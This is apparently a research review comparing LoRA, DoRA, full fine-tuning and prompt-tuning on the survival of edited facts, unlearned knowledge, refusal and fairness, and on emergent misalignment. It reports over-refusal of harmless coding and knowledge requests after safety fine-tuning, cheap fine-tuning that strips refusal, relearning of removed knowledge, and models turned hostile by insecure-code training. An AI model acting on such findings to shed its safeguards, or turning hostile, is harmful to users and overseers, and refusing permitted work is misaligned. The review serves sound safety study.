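DoRA and LoRA damaged edited facts about equally. Cheng and colleagues write that DoRA removes slightly more, but the table behind this claim has its two column headings swapped. In two cases, the DoRA results also match the pre-fine-tuning results to every digit on all three measures, which suggests a copying error. Without those two cases, the average losses recomputed from the raw scores are 31% for LoRA and 32% for DoRA. The extra rank that DoRA gets from rescaling columns made no clear difference.

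He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, also report that DoRA erases edits most, in their case in image generators. But in one test, where the edits balanced the share of men and women in pictures of six professions, full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA each shifted that balance by the same average amount, 0.115. The DoRA runs also used a more aggressive optimizer, so even a real difference might not have come from the form of DoRA's update.

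### Are AlphaEdit's edits more fragile?

Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's, but this pattern comes mostly from Llama2. With 1,000 CounterFact edits in that model, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 100% to 94% for MEMIT and from 99% to 52% for AlphaEdit. On the same test in GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit did better, falling from 100% to 89% while MEMIT fell from 93% to 78%. GPT-J kept nearly all of the edits made with either method.

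One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning concentrates on the directions that existing knowledge uses, which leaves an edit outside those directions unstable. It isn't clear why, because if the update stays within those directions, an edit outside them should survive better under the overlap hypothesis.

Another possible explanation is the size of the edit. AlphaEdit uses only the part of the key that lies outside the old directions, so it needs larger weights for the same effect, and a small shift in the key then changes the result more. Suppose later training in an earlier layer moves the new fact's key in the small example from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0.8)$. The unprojected edit still supplies 90% of the wanted change, but the projected edit supplies only 80%. It is an open question whether this happens in Llama2, but one could check by measuring how far the keys move during fine-tuning.

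Fewer edits survived when more had been made. In GPT-J with MEMIT, the zsRE success rate after LoRA was 89% with 100 edits, 85% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000, although all three were above 96% before fine-tuning. Edits can also be lost without any fine-tuning. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that when facts were edited into GPT-J one at a time, new edits made the model forget earlier ones, though MEMIT lost only about a third as many as ROME, an older method.

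### Losing an edit without restoring the old answer

Fine-tuning an edited model sometimes brings back the original answer, as it always would if it simply subtracted the edit, the way $\Delta_{\text{erase}}$ does in the small matrix. One model was edited to say that an Indian television program came from Poland, and after fine-tuning it answered India again. But fine-tuning can also produce a third answer. After another edit changed an engraver's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, the fine-tuned model answered London.

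Cheng and colleagues suggest, from examples like these, that when an edit is lost, the model often answers with a more common word of the same kind. Edits to common words such as "English" or "piano" tended to survive, and a few that had failed began to work after fine-tuning. They examined these cases by hand and did not count them, so the role of word frequency is only a hypothesis. Still, the London answer shows that an edit can fail without the model returning to its original answer.

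### Training only the layers without edits

An edit occupies known layers, so one can freeze them and train the rest. Cheng and colleagues did this with DoRA, and also tried the reverse. The table gives the share of edits that held, with average accuracy on the eight common-sense tests in parentheses:

| Model and edits | Before fine-tuning | All layers trained | Only edited layers trained | Only unedited layers trained |
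|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, AlphaEdit, 100 CounterFact facts | 100% | 61% (80%) | 66% (68%) | 72% (79%) |
| Llama2, AlphaEdit, 1,000 CounterFact facts | 99% | 57% (80%) | 58% (68%) | 60% (73%) |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, 100 zsRE facts | 99% | 90% (67%) | 96% (41%) | 86% (66%) |

The paper's claim that training either group of layers alone erases far more edits in Llama2 than training all of them seems to be a mistake. The comparison gives a success rate of 98% for 100 edits after training all layers, but this figure and the two beside it are identical to the paper's results for GPT2-XL. The first two columns above use its full Llama2 results instead, and the pattern disappears. In GPT-J, training only the unedited layers did erase slightly more edits than training all layers, by 3.5 points.

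Freezing the edited layers gave little or no protection, so changes to the matrices holding the edit cannot by themselves explain forgetting. When those matrices are frozen, the update to them is zero, and so are its rank, its norm and its overlap with the edit. The share of the 1,000 edits that Llama2 retained still fell by 39 percentage points.

Later fine-tuning could undo an edit in two ways. Training the layers before the edited ones can change the key, so that the lookup no longer retrieves the new value. Training the layers after them can change how the model uses that value. Llama2 has only a few layers before the edited ones and more than twenty after them. Training each group separately would show which effect matters more.

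Overlap could still explain the loss if it is measured across the whole network. The curvature formula includes every weight that affects the fact, including those in unedited layers, so an update to those layers can overlap with the fact's sensitive directions there. Testing this would require finding those directions in every layer, which is much harder than comparing an update with a known edit. The norm hypothesis could also explain the loss if the norm covers all layers. The study doesn't report the norms of its updates, so its results can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

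### When removed knowledge returns

A developer may also want to remove knowledge from a model, such as private or dangerous information. Li, Wang and colleagues treat this as a special case of editing, in which the new answer is a refusal or an empty response. Such an edit survives later fine-tuning if the removed knowledge does not return.

Knowledge removed from a model often returns after later fine-tuning. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), earlier experiments found that a small amount of harmless, loosely related data can bring it back, which suggests that the removal had only suppressed it. In the paper's theory, training on one text also changes the probabilities of related texts, so the new data can make the removed answers more likely without containing them. This theory covers knowledge that a model acquired in fine-tuning, but not knowledge from pretraining.

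*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) removed knowledge from models by training all the weights, then trained the models further with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The knowledge returned faster and more completely with LoRA. This is the opposite of what the rank hypothesis predicts, although a higher learning rate for LoRA could produce the same result. Further training on text that resembled the removed material in sentence structure restored more of it than training on text about the same topic.

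*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) examines models that were deliberately retrained to recover what unlearning had removed. Unlearning mostly changed a few dominant directions in the model's internal vectors, and those same directions recovered most during retraining, whether by full fine-tuning or by LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 or 64. This suggests that a rank of 8 is enough to reach these dominant directions. Because they are directions in the internal vectors rather than the weights, the result doesn't directly measure how much two weight updates overlap.

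The choice of fine-tuning method also affects the removal itself. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) compared matched runs and found that full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the targeted facts by 3.8 to 13.2 points more than LoRA did, and accuracy on facts the model was supposed to keep by 5.3 to 9.1 points more.

### How far a planted fact resembles safety training

Editing a fact changes a model much more narrowly than safety training does. MEMIT and AlphaEdit alter one matrix in each of five or six layers, and each fact depends on a particular key. Safety training adjusts weights across many layers using many examples, so refusal has to work for requests with very different wording.

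Edited facts often don't hold when the prompt is reworded. With 1,000 CounterFact edits from AlphaEdit, Llama2 gave the new answer to 68% of paraphrased prompts. After LoRA fine-tuning, it did so for 42%, about the same as an unedited model. Refusal may survive better because it doesn't depend on one wording, or worse because so many layers contribute to it. The survival rates of edited facts don't show which is true, so they shouldn't be read as estimates for refusal.

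The layer-freezing result is more likely to carry over, because it depends on how layers feed into one another rather than on how the developer made the edit. If it does, freezing the matrices that safety training changed most would not be enough to preserve refusal.

Edits made by ordinary training would be a closer comparison. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* reports that such training can write 100,000 facts into a model if it cycles through all of them repeatedly in small batches, instead of finishing one fact before starting the next. Fine-tuning those models on unrelated data would show whether facts learned that way last longer than facts written by formula.

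## How refusal and fairness change under each method

Later fine-tuning can remove refusal as well as edited facts. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed how easily refusal can be lost. They trained all the weights of the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service. They sent each model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

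Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets also weakened safety, though less. These datasets included Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that being helpful may conflict with refusing. Restricting the form of the update might reduce forgetting, but it won't help much if the model is learning from the data to comply.

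Parameter-efficient methods, such as LoRA, train only a small number of parameters. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison which found that some of these methods may disrupt safety even more than full fine-tuning.

Later results for LoRA on harmless data are mixed. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before LoRA fine-tuning and 95% after it. That model had more room to improve than the ones in *HyperSafe*, which may explain part of the difference.

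### Four methods on four models

Taraghi's group compared LoRA with IA3 and two prompt methods, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning. Prompt-Tuning puts a few trained vectors in front of the user's text, as if they were extra words, and P-Tuning is a more elaborate version of the same idea. Neither changes the model's weights. The study did not include full fine-tuning or DoRA, so it can't show whether LoRA protects safety better than either.

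They trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on about 20,800 harmless conversations, varying the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the training objective. Of the 264 resulting models, they dropped 10 that produced invalid outputs and 19 that had become very poor at conversation, which left 235. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect unsafe content, labeled each model's answers to Qi's 330 instructions. The safety score is the percentage of answers labeled safe.

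The fairness test consisted of 15,876 multiple-choice questions about social groups. In one example, a boy and a girl stay after class to talk to their math teacher, and the question is who is bad at math. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other adds facts that settle the question.

The table shows average changes from the original models, in percentage points, for the runs with five passes at the lower learning rate:

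| Method | Safety | Accuracy, ambiguous questions | Accuracy, settled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | +4.9 | −5.9 | +0.2 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +6.1 | −7.4 | −7.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | +7.1 | −6.0 | −8.1 |
| IA3 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompt-Tuning, 20 vectors | −6.3 | −9.4 | −12.5 |
| Prompt-Tuning, 100 vectors | −13.2 | −32.8 | −24.3 |
| P-Tuning, 20 vectors | −15.3 | −21.6 | −9.6 |
| P-Tuning, 100 vectors | +2.6 | −22.3 | −18.1 |

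Across all 235 models, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. IA3 raised safety significantly. LoRA also raised it, but the gain was not quite significant (p = 0.059), although the paper's summary describes both gains as significant. IA3 was also the most consistent method, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, compared with 10.9 for P-Tuning.

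IA3 doesn't always preserve fairness, even when safety hardly changes. It may have looked safe in the runs shown above because it barely changed the models. Those runs scaled the queries in attention, and the average effect on each of the four fairness measures (two of accuracy and two of bias) rounded to 0.000. When Taraghi and colleagues scaled the keys instead, accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by 8.5 points, while the safety gain stayed at about one point.

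### Whose safety improved?

LoRA's gain in safety is not good evidence that earlier safety training survived. Mistral's developers released it without safety-specific training, and before fine-tuning it scored only 55.2% on safety, compared with 93.9% for Llama, 92.1% for Gemma and 83.9% for Qwen. LoRA and IA3 often made Mistral safer, but most of that improvement was newly learned.

The results by type of harm support this reading. Safety rose significantly in only one of the 11 categories, malware. This was also Mistral's weakest category, with 13% of answers safe at the start. Mistral improved significantly more there than Llama or Gemma.

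Gemma is a better test of whether safety survives fine-tuning because it started out much safer. It was the only model whose safety fell significantly on average, and its safety fell in all 11 categories. Most of the decline came from the prompt methods, while LoRA and IA3 left its overall safety close to where it started.

Llama appeared to be the most stable model, but this is hard to judge because Taraghi's group excluded models that failed. The group trained 18 Llama models with Prompt-Tuning and dropped 13 for poor conversation and two more for invalid outputs, leaving at most three. It acknowledges that dropping failed models may understate the worst damage.

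LoRA's rank had no clear effect. Safety rose with rank and accuracy on settled questions fell, but with only four base models, neither trend was statistically significant. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of rank from that of the update's norm, because $\alpha$ stayed at 16, which by itself would tend to halve the norm as rank rose from 4 to 16.

### Fairness can fall while safety rises

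LoRA significantly lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions across the study but tended to raise safety. The same updates produced both changes, which fits the overlap hypothesis better than an explanation based on rank or norm alone. This is only weak support, because the study didn't measure overlap and part of the safety gain was new learning.

Fairness also changed differently across the base models. Qwen answered 95% of ambiguous questions correctly before fine-tuning and showed no clear average change. Llama started at 57%, and a quarter of its fine-tuned configurations lost 30 points or more. This made Llama one of the least stable models on fairness, although it was among the most stable on safety. Gemma's bias score on ambiguous questions improved, but its accuracy on them, only 28% before fine-tuning, fell.

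Fairness and safety fell further in some categories than the averages show. Accuracy fell most on questions about sexual orientation and nationality, and the categories that were fairest before fine-tuning generally got worse by the most. Similarly, child abuse and adult content were among the safest categories before fine-tuning but had some of the largest drops in safety.

Training on computer code had similar effects. In a further 96 models, it significantly lowered both safety and accuracy on ambiguous questions. Taraghi's group found no significant difference in overall safety between these models and matched ones trained on conversations.

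### Losing safety without changing a weight

Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave every weight matrix unchanged, so the rank, norm and overlap of the update are all zero. Yet these methods did the most damage in most settings. The trained vectors enter the model with the user's text and are processed by every layer, which can change the answer to a harmful request without altering anything the model learned. Taraghi's group suggests that this may bypass existing safeguards.

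No measure of the weight update can predict this kind of loss, but measures based on the model's internal vectors or on how far its outputs have shifted could still detect it. The result shows that refusal can disappear while the weights behind it are intact, though it doesn't refute the three hypotheses for methods that do change weights.

The ranking of methods is also less certain than the paper suggests. P-Tuning with 20 trained vectors lowered safety by 15.3 points, but with 50 or 100 it raised safety by more than IA3 did. This reversal contradicts the claim by Taraghi's group that such settings change the size of the effects but not the pattern between families of methods. The pattern did hold for accuracy on the fairness questions, where both prompt methods did worse than the original models with every number of vectors tested.

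### When a judge mistakes nonsense for harm

A fine-tuned model can also fail a safety test because it no longer answers properly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using rank 16 or 64 and adapting either two kinds of attention matrix or all the linear layers. They tested every run after each of five passes, which gave 400 checkpoints, on 1,840 harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 labeled harmful, before fine-tuning and at the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the new task:

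| Model | Before | Math problems | Science with reasoning | True or false | One-letter science answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

The Qwen models' alarming results in the last column come partly from single-letter answers to harmful questions, which Llama Guard often labeled unsafe. The models had learned the answer format of the new task and used it everywhere. A Llama model answered a request for help destroying evidence with just the word "FALSE", and Llama Guard labeled that unsafe too. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a serious fault, but their single-letter answers gave no help with anything harmful.

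This can distort comparisons between fine-tuning methods. The more thoroughly a method trains a model to use a rigid answer format, the more dangerous the method will look. Proposed remedies can also look more effective than they are. SafeLoRA, which projects some LoRA updates onto directions associated with safety training, cut the 48.7% for Qwen3-4B to 5.8% at nearly the same accuracy. It also made the answers more coherent, so it's unclear how much of the drop was a real gain in safety.

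Harmfulness peaked early in these runs, and by the fifth pass both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been originally. A study that stops after one pass may therefore measure a model near its most harmful, whatever the fine-tuning method. Vishnubhotla's group doesn't know why safety recovered.

This complicates the results of Springer and colleagues, who trained for one pass with full fine-tuning and three with LoRA. Some of LoRA's apparent advantage on their Llama model could come from the extra passes, but this is only a possibility because Vishnubhotla's group didn't test whether safety also recovers under full fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla's group also averaged their main curves over the two ranks and the two choices of layers, so the curves don't show whether rank mattered.

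Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers a model's measured harmfulness can depend on the test questions. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on math problems, its harmfulness was well below the original level on one benchmark and above it on another.

Incoherent answers mislabeled as unsafe probably don't explain why the prompt methods did badly in Taraghi's study. The group had already dropped the least coherent models from the main analysis. They also had GPT-4.1 label a sample of answers, with instructions to count an answer as safe if it gave no practical help with harmful conduct. GPT-4.1 labeled 32.5% of P-Tuning answers unsafe, Llama Guard 2 labeled 34.1% unsafe, and both ranked the methods in the same order.

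*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) counts only coherent refusals. An answer has to contain a standard refusal phrase near the start, and the text has to be reasonably predictable to the original model, so garbled text that includes "sorry" doesn't count. But a low refusal score can still mean either that the model complied or that it produced nonsense. Of the 91,090 answers in that study with both a refusal decision and a Llama Guard label, the two disagreed on 9,653, or about 11%, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

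### Is there a fair test of DoRA?

There seems to be no sound comparison of how well refusal survives under full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, reporting that fine-tuning on harmless data with LoRA, DoRA or PiSSA weakens safety. But Li, Si and colleagues designed the study to test their own method, which aims to keep the model's internal response to harmful requests unchanged. Testing whether separating length from direction, as DoRA does, protects refusal would require tuned learning rates and equal performance on the new task.

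DoRA and LoRA had similar results in the tests of general ability and edited facts, so a large difference in refusal would be surprising. It is still possible, because refusal may depend on different directions than those behaviors do.

*Safe LoRA* (2024) directly compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, but on openly harmful data. Full fine-tuning gave Llama-2-Chat a harmfulness score of 4.71 out of 5, about 0.1 higher than LoRA. Both methods destroyed nearly all of the model's safety, so this small gap is weak evidence of which would do more damage on harmless data.

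### When safety is the new lesson

Developers sometimes add safety training last, after a model has learned to reason, so the earlier behavior at risk is reasoning rather than refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman followed this order when they gave refusal training to two DeepSeek reasoning models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters. They tested safety on 310 harmful requests and reasoning on competition math, graduate-level science and programming.

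In the 7-billion-parameter model, the best LoRA versions matched or slightly beat the original model on math and programming and did slightly worse on science. They scored about 0.03 lower on safety than full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 14-billion-parameter model became about as safe with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, but its reasoning dropped slightly. Full fine-tuning lowered reasoning noticeably in both models.

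Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, ran a similar comparison on models that follow instructions but have no special training in reasoning. They used 4,000 harmful requests with safe answers, and in some full fine-tuning runs they mixed in 12,000 ordinary examples. The jailbreak column gives the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is safer:

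| Model and training | Jailbreak success | General knowledge | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 16.3% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
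| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, safety data | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.7% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 29.4% | 55.5% | 14.4% |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.2% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

The result is clearest for Llama, where LoRA made the model almost as safe as full fine-tuning did but lowered its general knowledge score by about one point instead of 45. Qwen and Mistral learned the safety behavior less completely with LoRA, so part of its advantage in preserving earlier abilities may come from learning less. But for Qwen, LoRA also beat full fine-tuning on mixed data in both safety and math, which learning less can't explain.

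Much of the apparent loss under full fine-tuning probably reflects a failure to answer rather than lost ability. Random guessing on the four-option multiple-choice knowledge test would score about 25%, so a score of 9.3% suggests that the model often didn't choose an option. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that these models frequently refused harmless requests. When they instead trained Llama on pairs of better and worse answers, full fine-tuning lowered its knowledge score to 11.8% but left its math score unchanged at 45.8%.

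Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw the same thing in programming, where their fully fine-tuned models often refused to write code unless the test supplied the opening words of the answer. A fully fine-tuned model may therefore still be able to reason but have learned to refuse far too broadly. If so, LoRA's advantage would come partly from teaching the model to refuse more narrowly, and not only from preserving its earlier abilities.

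LoRA also did well when Mou's group repeated safety training over three rounds, adding new kinds of attack. Llama's knowledge score ended at 53.7% with LoRA and 44.7% with full fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with the six-task experiment by Shuttleworth and colleagues, in which LoRA forgot more. But Mou's group used different training procedures for the two methods, so the gap may not come from LoRA's low-rank updates.

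### Rank and norm in safety training

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the 14-billion-parameter model with LoRA at ranks 1, 4, 8 and 64. Reasoning declined slightly from rank 1 to rank 8 and more at rank 64. Safety was also worse at rank 64 than at rank 4 or with full fine-tuning. They suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to train.

The drop in safety may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model learned less. Since $\alpha$ was also kept at 16 here, the rank-64 update would tend to have an eighth of the norm of the rank-1 update. If so, the decline in reasoning is more interesting, because a smaller update did more damage. Without the actual norms, however, this isn't firm evidence for the rank hypothesis.

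Mou's group found that LoRA's rank had only a slight effect. Very high ranks weakened the gain in safety, as they did in the reasoning models. But very low ranks reduced general ability more than higher ranks did, the opposite of what Xue and Mirzasoleiman found.

In experiments by Mou's group, what an update did mattered more than its size, which is hard to reconcile with the norm hypothesis. LoRA's updates had larger norms than those of full fine-tuning in most layers of Qwen and Llama, yet LoRA preserved more. Mixing ordinary data into full fine-tuning also made its updates much larger, but general ability suffered less.

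Changes in the model's internal vectors fit the same pattern. LoRA shifted the vectors less than full fine-tuning did on harmless requests and more on jailbreak attempts. The curvature formula would lead us to expect this from a large update in directions the model barely uses on harmless requests.

### Reducing the overlap on purpose

Both groups also compared the directions of the updates with those of the original weights. Mou's group took the eight strongest input directions of the update and of the original weights, and recorded the largest cosine between the two sets. It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used other measures and also found that LoRA's updates overlapped less with the original weights in most parts of the model, although the difference was sometimes small.

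Mou's group concludes that LoRA puts safety in a subspace that doesn't interfere with the model's other abilities. Their measurement is too limited to establish this, because it covers only the eight strongest directions out of thousands, and important abilities may depend on the weaker ones.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the idea by reducing the overlap between the LoRA updates and the original weights. They first penalized overlap during training, but the penalty made no significant difference at any strength they tried. Then they trained with ordinary LoRA and removed the part of each finished update that lay along the 64 strongest directions of the original matrix.

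Removing that part on both the input and output sides made the model less safe, so some of what it had learned about safety must have used those directions. To restore safety, they scaled up the rest of the update. At a given level of safety, the resulting models were sometimes slightly better than ordinary LoRA at math and science, but slightly worse at programming. If overlap with the strongest directions were the main cause of damage to reasoning, removing it should have helped more consistently. A weight matrix's strongest directions may be a poor predictor of which directions reasoning depends on.

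## How method and rank affect the spread of misbehavior from narrow training

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to hostile answers on unrelated topics, can occur even in a model that still refuses harmful requests. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, without any mention of the security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a quick way to make money and calling for the eradication of humanity.

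Researchers disagree about what causes this effect. Fine-tuning could wear away the model's safety training, which would be a kind of forgetting, or it could strengthen a trait the model already had. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which compared GPT-4o's internal representations before and after training, is a main source for the second view. If that view is right, the overlap hypothesis would apply to the directions that carry this trait.

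### How experimenters score it

In the usual test, the fine-tuned model answers eight open-ended questions many times each, and a judging model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, so garbled text doesn't count.

Published misalignment rates aren't always comparable, because some researchers divide by all answers and others only by the coherent ones. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and found misalignment in 4.8% of all answers, or 6.6% of coherent ones.

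The standard eight-question test can also miss a lot of misbehavior. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on thirteen datasets with LoRA at rank 32, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior. Models trained on insecure code had an average misbehavior rate of 0.00 on the standard test, but they became more discriminatory by 0.18 on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. Across all models and datasets, the standard test correlated well with the broader one (0.84), so it is a reasonable guide to how much models misbehave overall, but not to which kinds of misbehavior they show.

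### Insecure code under two methods

Drake and Eberstadt trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using either full fine-tuning or the LoRA variant rsLoRA at rank 32. As a control, they trained the same models on secure answers to the same requests.

After LoRA training, 3.4% of the instruction-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The base model's rates were 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively. In both models, the difference between insecure and secure training was statistically significant for LoRA but not for full fine-tuning. The misalignment rate after full fine-tuning stayed near zero in all four repeated runs.

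This contradicts the simplest form of the rank hypothesis. The rates are low, though, and depend on the prompt format. LoRA's rate was 4.8% when the test used the plain text format of the training data and 2.1% with the model's usual chat format.

The learning rates also differed, at 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt checked whether this mattered by running full fine-tuning at three rates, including LoRA's, for one to three passes over the data. No more than 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned in any of these runs. They report no similar search for LoRA, which usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, so their LoRA models may have been undertrained.

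Undertraining would probably make LoRA look safer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models with LoRA on several kinds of narrow data and found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. If the same holds here, a better-tuned LoRA run would have widened the gap between the methods.

### Does a higher rank help?

Drake and Eberstadt then varied LoRA's rank on the same insecure code, sampling 800 answers at each rank:

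| LoRA rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

The middle column matters because models trained on code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, which leaves fewer answers that could be hostile. Misalignment also fell with rank among prose answers, so the switch to code doesn't explain the trend.

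The cause may be the size of the update rather than rank itself. The paper gives no learning rate or $\alpha$ for this series, and rsLoRA scales $BA$ by $\alpha/\sqrt r$. If $\alpha$ stayed at 64, this factor fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64, and the norm of the update would be the same at every rank. If $\alpha$ was twice the rank, as in many other studies, the factor rose from 2 to 16, and the norm would be 64 times as large at rank 64 as at rank 1. Both norm estimates assume that the typical size of the entries of $B$ and $A$ doesn't change with rank.

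Each rank also had only one run, and runs at the same rank can differ widely. Rank 32 gave 5.1% here but 3.4% in the main comparison. In another of the LoRA runs, Drake and Eberstadt found one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, or 0.4%, compared with 6.6% in the table. That gap is about half the difference between rank 1 and rank 64.

The trend did not appear in smaller models. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

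### Moving toward or away from a "misaligned persona"

To see what had changed inside the models, Drake and Eberstadt estimated a direction associated with misaligned answers. They averaged a model's internal vectors over misaligned answers, did the same for aligned ones, and took the difference, $\hat P$. They call this the persona direction. They then measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the average internal vectors on a fixed set of prompts. If the shift is $\Delta$, then

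$$\cos(\Delta,\hat P)=\frac{\Delta\cdot\hat P}{\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert\hat P\rVert}$$

is positive when fine-tuning moves the model toward the persona direction and negative when it moves the model away.

The cosine was +0.17 for LoRA at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64, but −0.10 for full fine-tuning. No tested LoRA rank gave a negative value, so full fine-tuning isn't just the end point of raising LoRA's rank.

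These cosines are small, and even at rank 1 the persona direction accounts for only about 3% of the squared length of the shift. Drake and Eberstadt also estimated the direction from LoRA models that had become misaligned, which could bias the LoRA cosines toward positive values. Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona direction almost as much on secure code (average cosine −0.065) as on insecure code (−0.073). The negative value is therefore a general effect of full fine-tuning in this model rather than a response to insecure code.

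The contrast between secure and insecure code under LoRA is the stronger evidence. The cosine for secure code was about zero. In the weights, the LoRA update for insecure code lay along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.7 times for secure code and about 1.4 times for full fine-tuning on either. This fits the overlap hypothesis. The update could reach this direction through LoRA's intruder dimensions, but Drake and Eberstadt did not count them.

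Drift back toward the base model, the state before instruction and safety training, isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment, though it may affect refusal. All four instruction-tuned models drifted that way, and their changes had cosines of −0.75 to −0.80 with the direction from the base model to the instruction-tuned one. Full fine-tuning moved them about twice as far toward the base model as LoRA did, but produced almost no misaligned answers.

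### A shortcut for a small update?

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference between low-rank and full fine-tuning to capacity. In their explanation, a low-rank update has too few directions to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing trait that happens to make insecure code more likely. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill directly, without relying on that trait.

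FAR.AI, a research organization, had earlier proposed a similar idea in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* It predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, because a model trained at a very low rank could not learn anything new and one trained at a very high rank would behave as if fully fine-tuned. Misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B was highest at rank 1, so any peak in that model is at the bottom of the range.

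To test their explanation, Drake and Eberstadt measured how the training loss changed when they pushed the model's internal vectors along the persona direction. At the start of training, a push toward the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning the slope was only −0.004, as expected if the trait no longer helped the model fit the insecure code. They also found no sign that full fine-tuning had first strengthened the trait and then suppressed it, since misalignment did not exceed 0.75% at any checkpoint.

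However, the slope at the start was also −0.37 for secure code, so most of the benefit of moving in this direction seems to come from something secure and insecure code share, perhaps just the format of the answers.

The evidence that full fine-tuning learned a separate insecure-coding skill is weak too. By the end of training, 10.8% of the code from the model trained on insecure examples was insecure, compared with 9.7% from the model trained on secure ones. Midway through, the secure-code model had the higher rate, 17.2% against 10.6%. The secure-code model did have better average security scores from the second checkpoint on, but by only about 5 points out of 100 at the end. If full fine-tuning barely taught the model to write insecure code, that may be why it avoided emergent misalignment.

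### Was full fine-tuning's update too large?

Another possibility is that full fine-tuning avoided misalignment because it changed the weights so much that the model took a different path. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by adding a penalty on the squared distance between the new weights and the old:

| Strength of penalty | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
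| None | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

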